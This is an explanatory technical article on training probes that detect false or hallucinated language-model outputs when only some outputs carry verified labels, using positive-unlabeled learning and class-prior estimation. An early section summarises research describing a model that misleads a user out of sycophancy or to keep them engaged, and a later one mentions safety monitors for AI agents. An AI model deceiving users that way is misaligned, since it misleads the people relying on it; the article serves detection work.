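# Training truthfulness detectors when only some model outputs have verified labels

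## Truthfulness detectors and where their labels come from

A truthfulness detector is a classifier that scores how likely a language model's output is to be false or unsupported. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they write an invented date as fluently as a real one. Such an error is commonly called a hallucination. A person can catch it by looking up the date, but a deployed model produces far more text than people can check. A detector can score all of it with very little computation. Training a detector requires labels, which are verdicts on which outputs are truthful and which are hallucinated. Labels are scarce because people check only some outputs. They seldom choose those outputs at random, and some of their verdicts are wrong.

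### False, unsupported and deceptive outputs

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into two types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with knowledge about the world. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the model's instructions, the examples in its prompt, or text it wrote earlier. If a model summarizes a contract and adds a clause that isn't in it, the summary is unfaithful even if the clause is sensible. The broad definition covers both types by counting an output as hallucinated if it is false or if its source does not support it. A hallucinated output has the label y = 1 and a truthful one has y = 0, though some papers swap the two.

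Some papers define hallucination differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as hallucinated only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and, after the 2024 Paris Games, a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place. "Tokyo, 2021" is false but matches the training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a factual error, not a hallucination. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks where, according to the document, they took place, "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true. The benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) counts a wrong answer that expresses doubt as an error rather than a hallucination, because the model did not present it as fact. Under the broad definition, the same answer gets y = 1. Two detectors can therefore disagree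 about an output simply because their labelers followed different rules.

Deception is a separate matter because it depends on how a statement came about. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement relieves anxiety. The model could make this same statement for three reasons. It may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to contrary evidence but go along with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. Shi and colleagues call all three deception and place hallucination at the unplanned end of a scale. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) reserve the word for statements that contradict the model's internal representations,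 which excludes false statements made from ignorance.

Under the rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a false statement is not necessarily deceptive, and true statements can be deceptive if the model selects or frames them to mislead. A fact-checker determines only whether a claim is true, so labels based on fact-checks put honest mistakes and lies in the same class, y = 1, and misleading selections of true statements in the other.

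### How a linear probe works

Many detectors read the language model's internal activations instead of its text. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden-state vector h. In the models that *Grounding Probes* (2026) used, h has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries. A linear probe turns it into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h, and w·h is the sum of the entries multiplied by their weights. The number b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function σ maps the total to a value p between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction an output's hidden state lies.

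Logistic regression finds w and b from labeled examples, without changing the language model. Each example has a loss of −log p if its label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if its label is 0, and fitting chooses w and b to minimize the total loss. For a hallucinated answer (label 1), the loss is about 0.13 if p = 0.88 and about 2.1 if p = 0.12. In gradient descent, each example moves w by an amount proportional to (y − p)h, where y is the label. A wrong label therefore moves w in the wrong direction, and moves it most when the probe was right. Since w has thousands of entries and there may be few examples, practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights.

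Training a detector also requires choosing which h to use. *Grounding Probes* averages the hidden states over the response tokens. It leaves out the source passage tokens because they are the same for every response to that passage, whether or not the response is faithful. Once the language model has processed the text, scoring a response takes a single dot product and less than half a millisecond.

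### Measures of a detector

A detector raises an alarm by flagging any output that scores above a threshold. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of hallucinated outputs that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of truthful outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated, which is what a person responding to an alarm wants to know.

The best probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) caught about 70% of hallucinated names, dates and citations in long texts at a false-positive rate of 10%. If a detector did as well on 10,000 answers with a hallucination rate π of 0.20, it would catch 1,400 of the 2,000 hallucinated answers and flag 800 of the 8,000 truthful ones. Its precision would be 1,400 out of 2,200, or 64%.

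AUROC, which requires no threshold, is the chance that a random hallucinated output scores higher than a random truthful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one output from each class, it does not depend on π, as precision does. In practice, π varies a good deal. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, tested on long answers from two Llama models and found hallucination rates of 67% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger. These rates partly reflect their rule of counting an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities lacked support.

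### A probe from 2026

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* by Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) is fairly representative of current practice. They had Qwen3 models of three sizes answer trivia questions from TriviaQA, school mathematics problems from GSM8K and medical exam questions from MedQA. For TriviaQA, they trained on 10,000 answers and labelled each as right or wrong by substring match, which looks for a matching string of characters. The baseline probe is the formula above without b, fitted with the standard logistic regression routine in the software library scikit-learn. They chose the layer using a separate validation set.

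On new TriviaQA questions, this plain probe reached an AUROC of about 0.76 for every model size. On MedQA, its AUROC ranged from 0.51, close to chance, for the smallest model to 0.74 for the largest. Mrykhin and Malykh then inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input, which shifted the hidden states in a way that helped the probe. This raised the largest model's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.755 to 0.868 and reliably improved AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

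It is unclear whether such additions are necessary. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that plain logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.952, matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. In their data, hallucinated and truthful examples differed mainly by a shift of the average hidden state along one direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. But they used controlled pairs of examples and limit their claims to that setting. Mrykhin and Malykh's answers were not paired in this way, and the plain probe could be improved on their data.

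Neither version generalized well to a dataset it wasn't trained on. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, this time with Gemma 3 12B, the plain probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57, and the version with added vectors scored between 0.52 and 0.63. So it matters which outputs a probe's training labels cover, as well as how accurate those labels are.

### Who supplies the labels

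Human fact-checkers are the most obvious source of labels, but also the slowest. Du, Xiao and Li (2024) point out in *HaloScope* that annotators must judge many outputs on a wide range of subjects, and must keep doing so as models and their outputs change. Obeso and colleagues had a human annotator verify a sample of only 50 text spans, citing the time the work takes. Nearly all outputs therefore go unchecked by humans. Labels collected for one model may still be useful for another, however. When Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for one model on annotated text from another, its AUROC stayed within 0.02 of the result from training on the model's own text.

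Once someone has written the questions and reference answers, comparing an output with its reference takes almost no effort. Mrykhin and Malykh matched strings, while Du and colleagues used a learned similarity score and accepted an answer as truthful if it scored above 0.5 against the reference. This labels every answer in the dataset but leaves all other outputs unchecked, including most of what users ask for, such as advice, summaries, and long explanations with dozens of claims. Short answers are an imperfect substitute for these. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind on long text, however many short examples they added.

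An LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs, falls between the two in cost. The task is simple when the judge has a reference answer, and Fujikawa and Sato used GPT-5 mini for it. Without a reference answer, the judge has to search for evidence. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the names, dates, citations and similar items in each text, look them up on the web and mark each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two as hallucinated, so some of their y = 1 labels mean only that the judge could not confirm the item. They call the procedure expensive and published the resulting datasets for others to reuse. The judge does not label text outside the items it picks out. For their trivia data, Obeso and colleagues also sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every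 time or wrong every time, which removes the borderline cases.

User complaints are free and come from real use, but they are one-sided. A user who spots a false answer may report it, but hardly anyone writes in to confirm that an answer was true. Other fields have long had similar data. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) mentions email, where users tag some spam and leave the rest untagged, and medical records, which list the diseases that doctors diagnosed but not the ones a patient does not have. A user's silence does not show that an answer was true, just as a missing diagnosis does not show that a patient is healthy. A user who believed a false answer has no reason to complain, so the most convincing hallucinations are probably the most likely to stay unchecked.

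### Three kinds of incomplete labels

These sources leave the person training a detector in one of three situations.

When labels come from complaints, some outputs are confirmed hallucinations, many are unchecked, and none are confirmed truthful. Learning from data with labels for only one class is called positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, where "positive" means the labeled class. The labeled class can also be the truthful one, as when a database supplies true statements and no false ones.

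A small fact-checking budget is enough to label a few outputs from both classes. This allows semi-supervised learning, which is much easier than learning with labels from only one class. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) used 32 labeled answers and a large unlabeled set to reach an AUROC of 0.842 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 0.855 using full labels. They also used the proportion of hallucinated answers among the 32 to estimate the proportion in the unlabeled set. This is reasonable if the 32 were chosen at random, but it can't be done if every labeled answer is hallucinated.

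String matching and LLM judges label every output on a benchmark, but some of the labels are wrong. Researchers call this label noise.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that detecting hallucinations can require labeled examples of both true and false statements. Their detector receives true statements one after another, may ask whether the language model can produce a given statement, and must eventually settle on whether the model ever produces a false one. For most collections of possible "worlds", each a set of true statements, no method can do this, because seeing more true statements never exposes the error of a detector that accepts too many statements as true. If the detector also receives false statements with labels, the task becomes possible for every countable collection. The result concerns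 a yes-or-no verdict on a whole model and makes no assumption about which world is likelier, so it does not rule out a useful probe. PU learning handles the lack of labeled negatives by making assumptions about the classes or the labeling. Bekker and Davis explain that without such an assumption, there is no way to tell whether an unlabeled output is a negative or a positive that nobody labeled.

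### Unchecked outputs treated as truthful

The simplest thing to do with one-class labels is to give every unchecked output the label 0 and run logistic regression as usual. Let s = 1 for a confirmed hallucination and s = 0 for an unchecked output. Suppose that users reported, and staff confirmed, 500 of the 2,000 hallucinated answers in the example above:

| | Confirmed (s = 1) | Unchecked (s = 0) | Total |
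|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (y = 1) | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Truthful (y = 0) | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The developer knows only the bottom row. Training on s instead of y labels 1,500 hallucinated answers "truthful", an error rate of 75% among hallucinated answers, but mislabels no truthful answers. Bekker and Davis call this one-sided label noise. The error rate across the 9,500 unchecked answers is only 15.8%, but the 75% rate matters more for the probe because, among hallucinated answers, three examples pull the score down for every one that pulls it up.

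Obeso and colleagues do something similar on purpose. They give the label 0 to every token outside the items their judge picked out, although nobody checked those tokens. To limit the effect of wrong labels, they give tokens inside those items ten times the weight, so the probe is penalized little for giving a high score to a hallucination the judge missed.

The checking probability, e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x), is the chance that a hallucinated output with features x is caught and labeled. Its average over all hallucinated outputs, c, is 500/2,000 = 0.25 here. The 500 labeled outputs are a fair sample of the 2,000 hallucinated ones if e(x) is the same for all of them, but not if users catch some kinds of error more readily than others. The developer can count the share of all answers that carry a confirmed label, πc = 0.05, but cannot observe π or c separately.

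Du and colleagues model unlabeled data as a mixture of hallucinated outputs (a share π) and truthful ones (1 − π). The right value of π depends on how the data were collected. In the example, the 500 confirmed hallucinations came from the same 10,000 answers, so hallucinations make up 15.8% of what remains. If the developer had instead taken the confirmed cases from an old complaints file and drawn a fresh sample of unchecked answers, the share would be the full 20%. Most PU methods work in either case, but Bekker and Davis warn that the derivations differ and that software written for one case gives wrong numbers on the other.

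## Training on confirmed hallucinations and unchecked outputs

A naive probe is trained with the label 0 on every unchecked output, so it estimates P(s = 1 | x), the chance that an output with features x is a confirmed hallucination. The developer wants P(y = 1 | x), the chance that the output is a hallucination, confirmed or not. Elkan and Noto showed in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008) that under one assumption these two probabilities differ only by a constant factor.

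### A score that cannot exceed c

An output gets a label only if it is hallucinated and someone catches it, so

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) · e(x)

Elkan and Noto assume that the checking probability e(x) is the same number c for every hallucinated output. This is the "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption, and real complaints probably violate it. Under SCAR,

P(s = 1 | x) = c · P(y = 1 | x)

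In the example of 10,000 answers, c is 0.25. An answer that is certain to be hallucinated scores 0.25, and one with a 50% chance of being hallucinated scores 0.125, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. The failure is easy to miss because a detector that flags nothing still matches 95% of the labels it was trained on.

Multiplying every score by 0.25 does not change the ranking, so the naive probe needs no correction if staff work down a list from the highest score. Its AUROC is also unchanged. Anyone who wants a probability needs to divide each score by c. For a fixed threshold, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.5c, here 0.125, has the same effect as dividing the scores.

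To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the naive probe's scores over confirmed hallucinations held out of training. If outputs with those features are always hallucinated, then P(y = 1 | x) = 1 and each score should equal c. The highest score in the held-out data should also equal c, but it depends on a single example and is much noisier. In a simulation with 20% of the positives labeled, averaging over 20 labeled points gave an estimate of 0.193.

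This average is too low when hallucinated and truthful outputs overlap, as they evidently do for a probe with an AUROC of 0.76. Suppose the true P(y = 1 | x) averages 0.6 over the hallucinated answers. The estimate of c is then 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and dividing by 0.15 instead of 0.25 makes every probability 1.67 times too large. An answer with a 30% chance of being hallucinated is assigned a 50% chance. A smaller problem is that logistic regression can only approximate the naive probe's target, because the sigmoid levels off at 1 and the target levels off at 0.25.

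Elkan and Noto also offer a version that trains a second classifier. They enter each unchecked output twice, once as hallucinated with weight v and once as truthful with weight 1 − v, where

v = ((1 − c) / c) · g / (1 − g)

and g is the naive score. For an answer with g = 0.125, v is 0.43. This is a little below the even odds that the answer had at the outset, because the absence of a complaint is weak evidence of truth.

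They tested both versions on a protein database with 2,453 known members and 4,906 unlabeled records, 348 of which were also members. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.931 for division by c and 0.942 for weighting. Both are close to the 0.947 achieved with full labels, but 88% of the members in this test had labels. A developer who relies on complaints might have labels for a quarter of the hallucinations, or far fewer.

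### A loss that needs no truthful labels

Another approach changes the loss, so that the probe's output is an ordinary probability from the start. Write L₁ = −log p and L₀ = −log(1 − p) for an output's logistic loss under the labels 1 and 0. With full labels, the average loss, or risk, would be

R = π · E_H[L₁] + (1 − π) · E_T[L₀]

where E_H and E_T are averages over hallucinated and truthful outputs. Under SCAR, the confirmed hallucinations provide an estimate of E_H. Nothing provides E_T directly, but the pool of all outputs is a mixture of the two classes:

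E_U[L₀] = π · E_H[L₀] + (1 − π) · E_T[L₀]

Solving for the last term and substituting it into R gives

R = π · E_H[L₁] + E_U[L₀] − π · E_H[L₀]

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) credits this formula to du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama. It is called the unbiased PU risk because its average over repeated samples equals the risk under full labels. The developer has to supply π.

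The same algebra works for counting errors. For the detector that catches 70% of hallucinated answers and flags 10% of truthful ones, the developer can observe that it flags 2,200 of the 10,000 answers, a share of 0.22, and 70% of the confirmed hallucinations. Flagged hallucinations make up 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 of all answers, so false alarms make up 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.08. Missed hallucinations make up another 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. The error rate is therefore 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14, the same as full labels would give, and the developer can calculate it without verifying any truthful answers.

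### Estimates below zero

The difference E_U[L₀] − π · E_H[L₀] represents the loss on truthful outputs, which can't be negative, but its estimate can be. Suppose a flexible model memorizes the 500 confirmed hallucinations and flags only those, while the pool is a separate sample of 10,000 answers. The model flags nothing in the pool, but the formula still subtracts 0.20 × 1 for the confirmed cases, so the estimated share of false alarms and the estimated error rate are both −20%. This model would catch almost no hallucinations in new answers, yet training favors it because training minimizes the estimated risk. With the logistic loss, the estimate has no lower bound, because L₀ on a confirmed hallucination grows without limit as its score rises, and the formula subtracts it.

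*Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization* (2022) measures this effect. In one setting, tree ensembles trained with the unbiased risk on newsgroup posts had an estimated training error of −0.48 but a real test error of 0.56, worse than random guessing.

Kiryo and colleagues replace the difference with zero whenever it is negative:

R = π · E_H[L₁] + max{0, E_U[L₀] − π · E_H[L₀]}

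In practice they compute the difference on each small batch of training data. If it is negative, the next step of gradient descent pushes it back up, which undoes some of the memorization. The resulting estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. For the tree ensembles on newsgroup posts, the change brought the training error to 0.00 and the test error down to 0.15. Kiryo and colleagues trained deep networks on four datasets with 1,000 labeled positives each and found that the unbiased risk overfitted on all of them, while the non-negative version did not. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative version to data with unequal class sizes and positives that are hard to tell from negatives.

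### Linear probes with more weights than examples

Truthfulness probes often have more inputs than training examples. Even a linear probe can then almost always fit any assignment of labels, so it can memorize which answers someone happened to confirm. For example, the thesis *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) used a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries and a TruthfulQA dataset of 1,634 examples, for training and testing together. Kiryo and colleagues report that linear models usually don't overfit the unbiased risk, but their linear example had 784 inputs and 60,000 training images.

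The logistic loss makes the consequence easy to work out. Write z for the sum w·h + b. Since L₁ − L₀ = −z, the unbiased risk simplifies to

R = E_U[L₀] − π · E_H[z]

If the probe can separate the confirmed hallucinations from the whole pool, it can give every confirmed case z = M and every pool answer z = −M. As M grows, E_U[L₀] approaches zero and the remaining term is −0.20M. Larger weights always lower the risk, so training never converges.

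An unpenalized probe trained on few examples therefore faces the same danger as a deep network. The penalty on large weights that most practitioners already use prevents this, and the guarantee that Kiryo and colleagues prove for linear models also assumes bounded weights. With a penalty, the unbiased risk has another advantage for linear probes, because the logistic loss makes it convex and gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. However, the strength of the penalty matters more than in ordinary training, and the developer has to choose it without any verified truthful outputs.

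### Confirmed cases from inside or outside the pool

Elkan and Noto derived their correction for a single set of outputs, some of which are labeled. The unbiased risk applies to two independent samples, one of confirmed hallucinations and one of all outputs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) call these the one-sample and two-sample settings in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*. A log with complaints about some of its answers is one-sample data, while an old complaints file combined with a new log is two-sample data.

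A developer who has one-sample data but uses the unbiased risk anyway would naturally take the 9,500 unchecked answers as the pool. These answers have a lower hallucination rate of 15.8%. The detector from the earlier calculation flags 1,850 of them, or 19.5%. Subtracting 0.14 leaves 0.055 for false alarms, but the true figure is 0.08. Because the formula understates false alarms by about a third, training produces a probe that flags too much.

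Wang and colleagues fix this by putting the confirmed cases back into the pool, so that they count both as confirmed hallucinations and as ordinary outputs. The detector then flags 2,200 of 10,000, and the arithmetic is correct. On a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the fix raised accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9% for the unbiased risk and from 82.0% to 85.5% for the non-negative one. Without the fix, accuracy fell as the number of labeled positives rose, because removing more positives distorts the pool further. The results include exceptions, although Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. On the image dataset ImageNette, the fix raised the non-negative version's accuracy by about one point but lowered its AUROC from 0.866 to 0.839.

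The opposite mistake is to divide by c with two-sample data. If the developer trains a naive probe on n confirmed cases from an old file against N fresh answers, its score g satisfies

g / (1 − g) = (n / (πN)) · P(y = 1 | x)

The score still ranks answers correctly, but it is no longer a constant multiple of the probability of hallucination. With 500 old complaints and 10,000 fresh answers, a certain hallucination scores 0.20, and dividing by 0.20 turns a true probability of 0.50 into 0.56. With 5,000 old complaints, the same correction gives 0.78, so the size of the error depends on how many old complaints the developer included. The method still did well on Elkan and Noto's protein records, which were also two-sample data, so the mistake isn't always serious.

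### When only truthful outputs are verified

Sometimes the labels run the other way. An editor may approve answers for publication and leave the rest unexamined, so the developer has verified truths and no verified hallucinations. The derivations carry over with the classes exchanged:

R = (1 − π) · E_T[L₀] + E_U[L₁] − (1 − π) · E_T[L₁]

The naive probe now treats every unchecked output as hallucinated. If editors have verified a random quarter of the truthful answers, even a plainly truthful answer gets a hallucination score of 0.75, so a threshold of 0.5 flags every output.

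A verified truth is also less informative than a confirmed hallucination when hallucinations are the minority. In Kiryo and colleagues' error bounds, the uncertainty due to n labeled examples is proportional to the labeled class's share of all outputs, divided by √n. With π = 0.20, that share is 0.80 for truths and 0.20 for hallucinations, so a developer would need 16 times as many verified truths as confirmed hallucinations to reach the same uncertainty.

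Two studies from 2026 have labels of this kind, though neither is about truthfulness. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) audit LLM judges that pick the better of two responses. Their labeled data are preferences that people confirmed, and their unlabeled data are the judge's unreviewed verdicts. They represent each comparison as the difference between the two responses' embedding vectors, which come from a fixed model. They then match a preset fraction of the unreviewed comparisons to the confirmed ones at the smallest total distance, and reverse the judge's verdict on comparisons that match poorly. This method does not use the PU risk, but it still needs something like π, because their proof requires the matched fraction to be no larger than the true share of correct verdicts.

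Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, come closer to a detector that reads activations. They study safety monitors for AI agents and find that 39% to 58% of the alarms concern safe behavior. They start from a small set of runs known to be safe and use the monitor's internal representations to rank the alarms, so that reviewers see the likely false ones first. SCAR cannot hold because none of the known safe runs raised an alarm, while all the safe runs they are trying to find did. Their method is designed for this mismatch and reached an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.644, which was 5 to 17 points above eight existing PU methods.

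### Evidence from truthfulness probes and from other data

No published study appears to have trained a truthfulness probe with a PU risk. Du and colleagues and Park and colleagues instead learn from unlabeled outputs by guessing their labels. *Fast, High-Recall Hallucination Flagging in Large Language Models*, an undated proposal for a master's thesis, names PU learning as its main method but has no results yet. It would label most of its "confirmed" hallucinations using automatic signals, such as disagreement between repeated answers. Some outputs labeled this way would be true, which would violate the assumption in all the derivations above that every labeled hallucination is real.

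The case for PU methods on hidden states therefore rests on the mathematics and on results from other kinds of data. In the broadest comparison, Wang and colleagues benchmarked 17 algorithms on two image datasets and two smaller tabular ones. No algorithm was best in every test, and some of the early, simple ones did well. On one CIFAR-10 task, the plain unbiased risk with confirmed cases returned to the pool reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the best method. A developer with a linear probe probably loses little by starting with the simple version.

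The benchmark also covers how to choose settings such as the penalty strength. Wang and colleagues found that many earlier papers had tuned their methods on verified negatives, which real users of PU learning don't have. One substitute is a proxy AUROC, the chance that a held-out confirmed hallucination scores higher than an unchecked output. In the running example, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a proxy of about 0.84, because 15.8% of the unchecked answers are hallucinated and a confirmed case outranks those only half the time. Under SCAR, the proxy increases with the true AUROC, so it can be used to pick the better of two probes without knowing π. It doesn't help set the threshold, though. One algorithm tuned this way on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.926 but an accuracy of exactly 50%.

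A newer approach requires no training on the user's data. In *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on a stream of synthetic PU problems. A user gives it the labeled positives and the unlabeled examples as one table, and it returns a probability for every unlabeled row in a single pass. Its average AUROC on 20 tabular tasks was 0.882, compared with 0.841 for the best of four conventional methods. But Liu and colleagues trained it on tables with at most 20 columns and make no claim about its performance on wider ones, so a developer would first have to compress the hidden states to 20 dimensions or fewer. The synthetic problems were also generated under SCAR.

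### How many labels the theory requires

A developer with some money for fact-checking could buy verified truthful outputs instead of relying on unchecked ones. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result on when the unchecked outputs are the better resource. With n_H confirmed hallucinations, n_U pool outputs and n_T verified truths, the error bound for PU learning is tighter than the one for ordinary training if

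π / √n_H + 1 / √n_U < (1 − π) / √n_T

With 500 confirmed hallucinations, 10,000 unchecked answers and π = 0.20, the left side is 0.019, and the inequality holds when n_T is below about 1,780. By this measure, the unchecked answers are about as useful as 1,780 randomly chosen verified truths. The comparison uses error bounds rather than actual errors, and it assumes that SCAR holds and that the value of π is correct.

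Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove how many confirmed hallucinations and unchecked outputs training needs in the worst case, when the confirmed cases are drawn independently of the pool. Here ε is the error a developer will accept beyond that of the best possible probe, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that equals 4,097 for a linear probe on 4,096 entries. If π is known, the required numbers of confirmed hallucinations and pool outputs both grow in proportion to d/ε². Halving ε therefore quadruples both, and no quantity of unchecked outputs makes up for too few confirmed hallucinations. Ordinary training with full labels scales in the same way, so lacking truthful labels multiplies the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, apart from logarithmic terms.

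The developer does not need to know π if some probe classifies every output correctly. The developer can then choose a probe that flags all the confirmed hallucinations and as few pool outputs as possible, and d/ε examples of each kind are enough, again up to logarithmic terms. Truthfulness probes are far from perfect, however, and Mansouri and Ben-David show that for imperfect probes, no method can guarantee an error close to the best probe's without π or some further assumption. The best possible guarantee is the best probe's error multiplied by the ratio of the larger of π and 1 − π to the smaller. At π = 0.20 this ratio is 4, so if the best linear probe were wrong about 5% of outputs, the guarantee would be an error of 20%, which a detector that flags nothing also achieves.

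## Estimating how many unchecked outputs are hallucinated

The developer needs c to correct the naive probe's scores, which are divided by it, and π to compute the PU risk. The developer can calculate either number from the other, because their product is the share of answers with a confirmed label, 0.05 in the running example. But the developer can't determine π from confirmed hallucinations and unchecked outputs without also assuming something about the truthful outputs.

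### Why the data give only an upper limit

Let P_H(A), P_T(A) and P_U(A) be the shares of hallucinated, truthful and all outputs whose hidden states fall in a region A. Then

P_U(A) = π · P_H(A) + (1 − π) · P_T(A)

The developer can estimate P_U from the whole pool and, under SCAR, P_H from the confirmed cases. Nothing provides P_T, so the data can't rule out a hallucination rate lower than the true one. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 answers are hallucinated. A claim that only 1,000 are hallucinated would also fit the data if a random half of the hallucinated answers were counted as truthful. The pool would stay the same, the confirmed cases would still look like a fair sample of the class, and no verified truthful answers would contradict the claim. The same argument works in this example for any rate down to 0.05, the share that staff have already confirmed. *Classification with Asymmetric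 Label Noise* (2013) gives the general form of the argument and credits it to Blanchard and colleagues.

Rates that are too high can be ruled out. Dividing the equation by P_H(A) gives

P_U(A) / P_H(A) = π + (1 − π) · P_T(A) / P_H(A)

This ratio is never below π, so its smallest value over all regions is the highest hallucination rate that fits the data. This minimum equals π only if hallucinations vastly outnumber truthful outputs in some region, an assumption statisticians call irreducibility. A stricter version requires an anchor region, which contains hallucinations and no truthful outputs.

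Suppose that truthful outputs are never less than a tenth as dense as hallucinations, even in the most suspicious region. With π = 0.20, the smallest ratio is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.28. Using this ratio as the estimate of π gives a value that is too high, and more data would make the developer more certain of 0.28 without correcting the error. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) show in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* that the smallest ratio equals π divided by the highest value of P(y = 1 | x). That value is 0.71 here, and the estimate is too high because no output is certain to be hallucinated.

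Zhu and colleagues expect the assumption to fail when the features leave some uncertainty about every case, as when a shop predicts purchases from customers' demographics. Lucky guesses could make it fail for a truthfulness probe too. If a model guesses among four options and its hidden state is the same whether or not the guess is right, a quarter of these guesses are true. If no other outputs are more likely to be hallucinated, P(y = 1 | x) never exceeds 0.75 and the estimate is 0.27.

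The proportion of hallucinated outputs can sometimes be estimated even when the two classes overlap. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. They overlap everywhere, but far enough into the tail of one, the other becomes negligible by comparison. Irreducibility therefore holds, contrary to the claim in *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) that it fails if every example could belong to either class. Lee, Seo and Lim's finding that hallucinated and truthful hidden states differ mainly by a shift of the mean is encouraging because it resembles this example, but estimation is still difficult because very few outputs lie that far into the tail.

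### Three estimators

Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, try different values of π. For each, they subtract π times the confirmed cases' distribution from the pool's distribution and rescale the remainder. If π is too high, the remainder is negative in some region, so it can't be a probability distribution.

To detect this without estimating densities, the method uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are, to represent each sample by an average in a new space. It then measures the distance from the remainder to the nearest average that some weighting of the data points can produce. In theory, this distance is zero until the trial value passes the smallest ratio, and then it rises. In real samples the rise is gradual, so the algorithm searches for the point where the slope crosses a threshold.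 There are two rules of thumb for setting the threshold, and the version that uses the second is called KM2.

Thousands of dimensions are a problem for KM2. Ramaswamy and colleagues compressed their two widest datasets to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. For hidden states, those directions may not be the ones that separate hallucinations from truths. KM2 also does worse with few labels. In *Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) found that its estimates drift toward 0.5 when labels are scarce.

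Bekker and Davis's method, TIcE, estimates c. Under SCAR, the confirmed share of the outputs in any region is at most c on average, and equals c if the whole region is hallucinated. TIcE splits the data into five parts and grows a decision tree on one of them, dividing the outputs by one feature at a time to find regions rich in confirmed cases. It then uses the other four parts to calculate the confirmed share in each of those regions, subtracts a margin for chance, and keeps the highest result. It repeats this for each part, averages the results to estimate c, and converts that estimate to π.

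The margin can cause large errors when few hallucinations have labels. In the running example, a region of 1,000 answers that are all hallucinated would contain about 250 confirmed cases. After subtracting the margin, TIcE would estimate c as 0.18 instead of 0.25, and π as 0.27. If only 71% of the region were hallucinated, the estimate of π would be 0.39. Such regions are also hard to find with a tree that splits on single entries of h, because a probe's signal is usually spread over many entries. A developer could give the tree the probe's score instead.

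*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces best bin estimation, which uses a naive probe to score held-out sets of confirmed hallucinations and unchecked outputs. For each cutoff, the method divides the share of unchecked outputs scoring above it by the share of confirmed hallucinations scoring above it. The detector in the earlier examples flags 22% of all answers and 70% of hallucinated ones, so its ratio is 0.31. Raising the cutoff usually brings the ratio closer to π but leaves fewer outputs to count. The method picks the cutoff where the upper confidence limit on the ratio is lowest.

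The table applies this to a probe with an AUROC of 0.76, like Mrykhin and Malykh's on trivia. It assumes normally distributed scores with the same spread in each class, π = 0.20, and 500 held-out confirmed cases.

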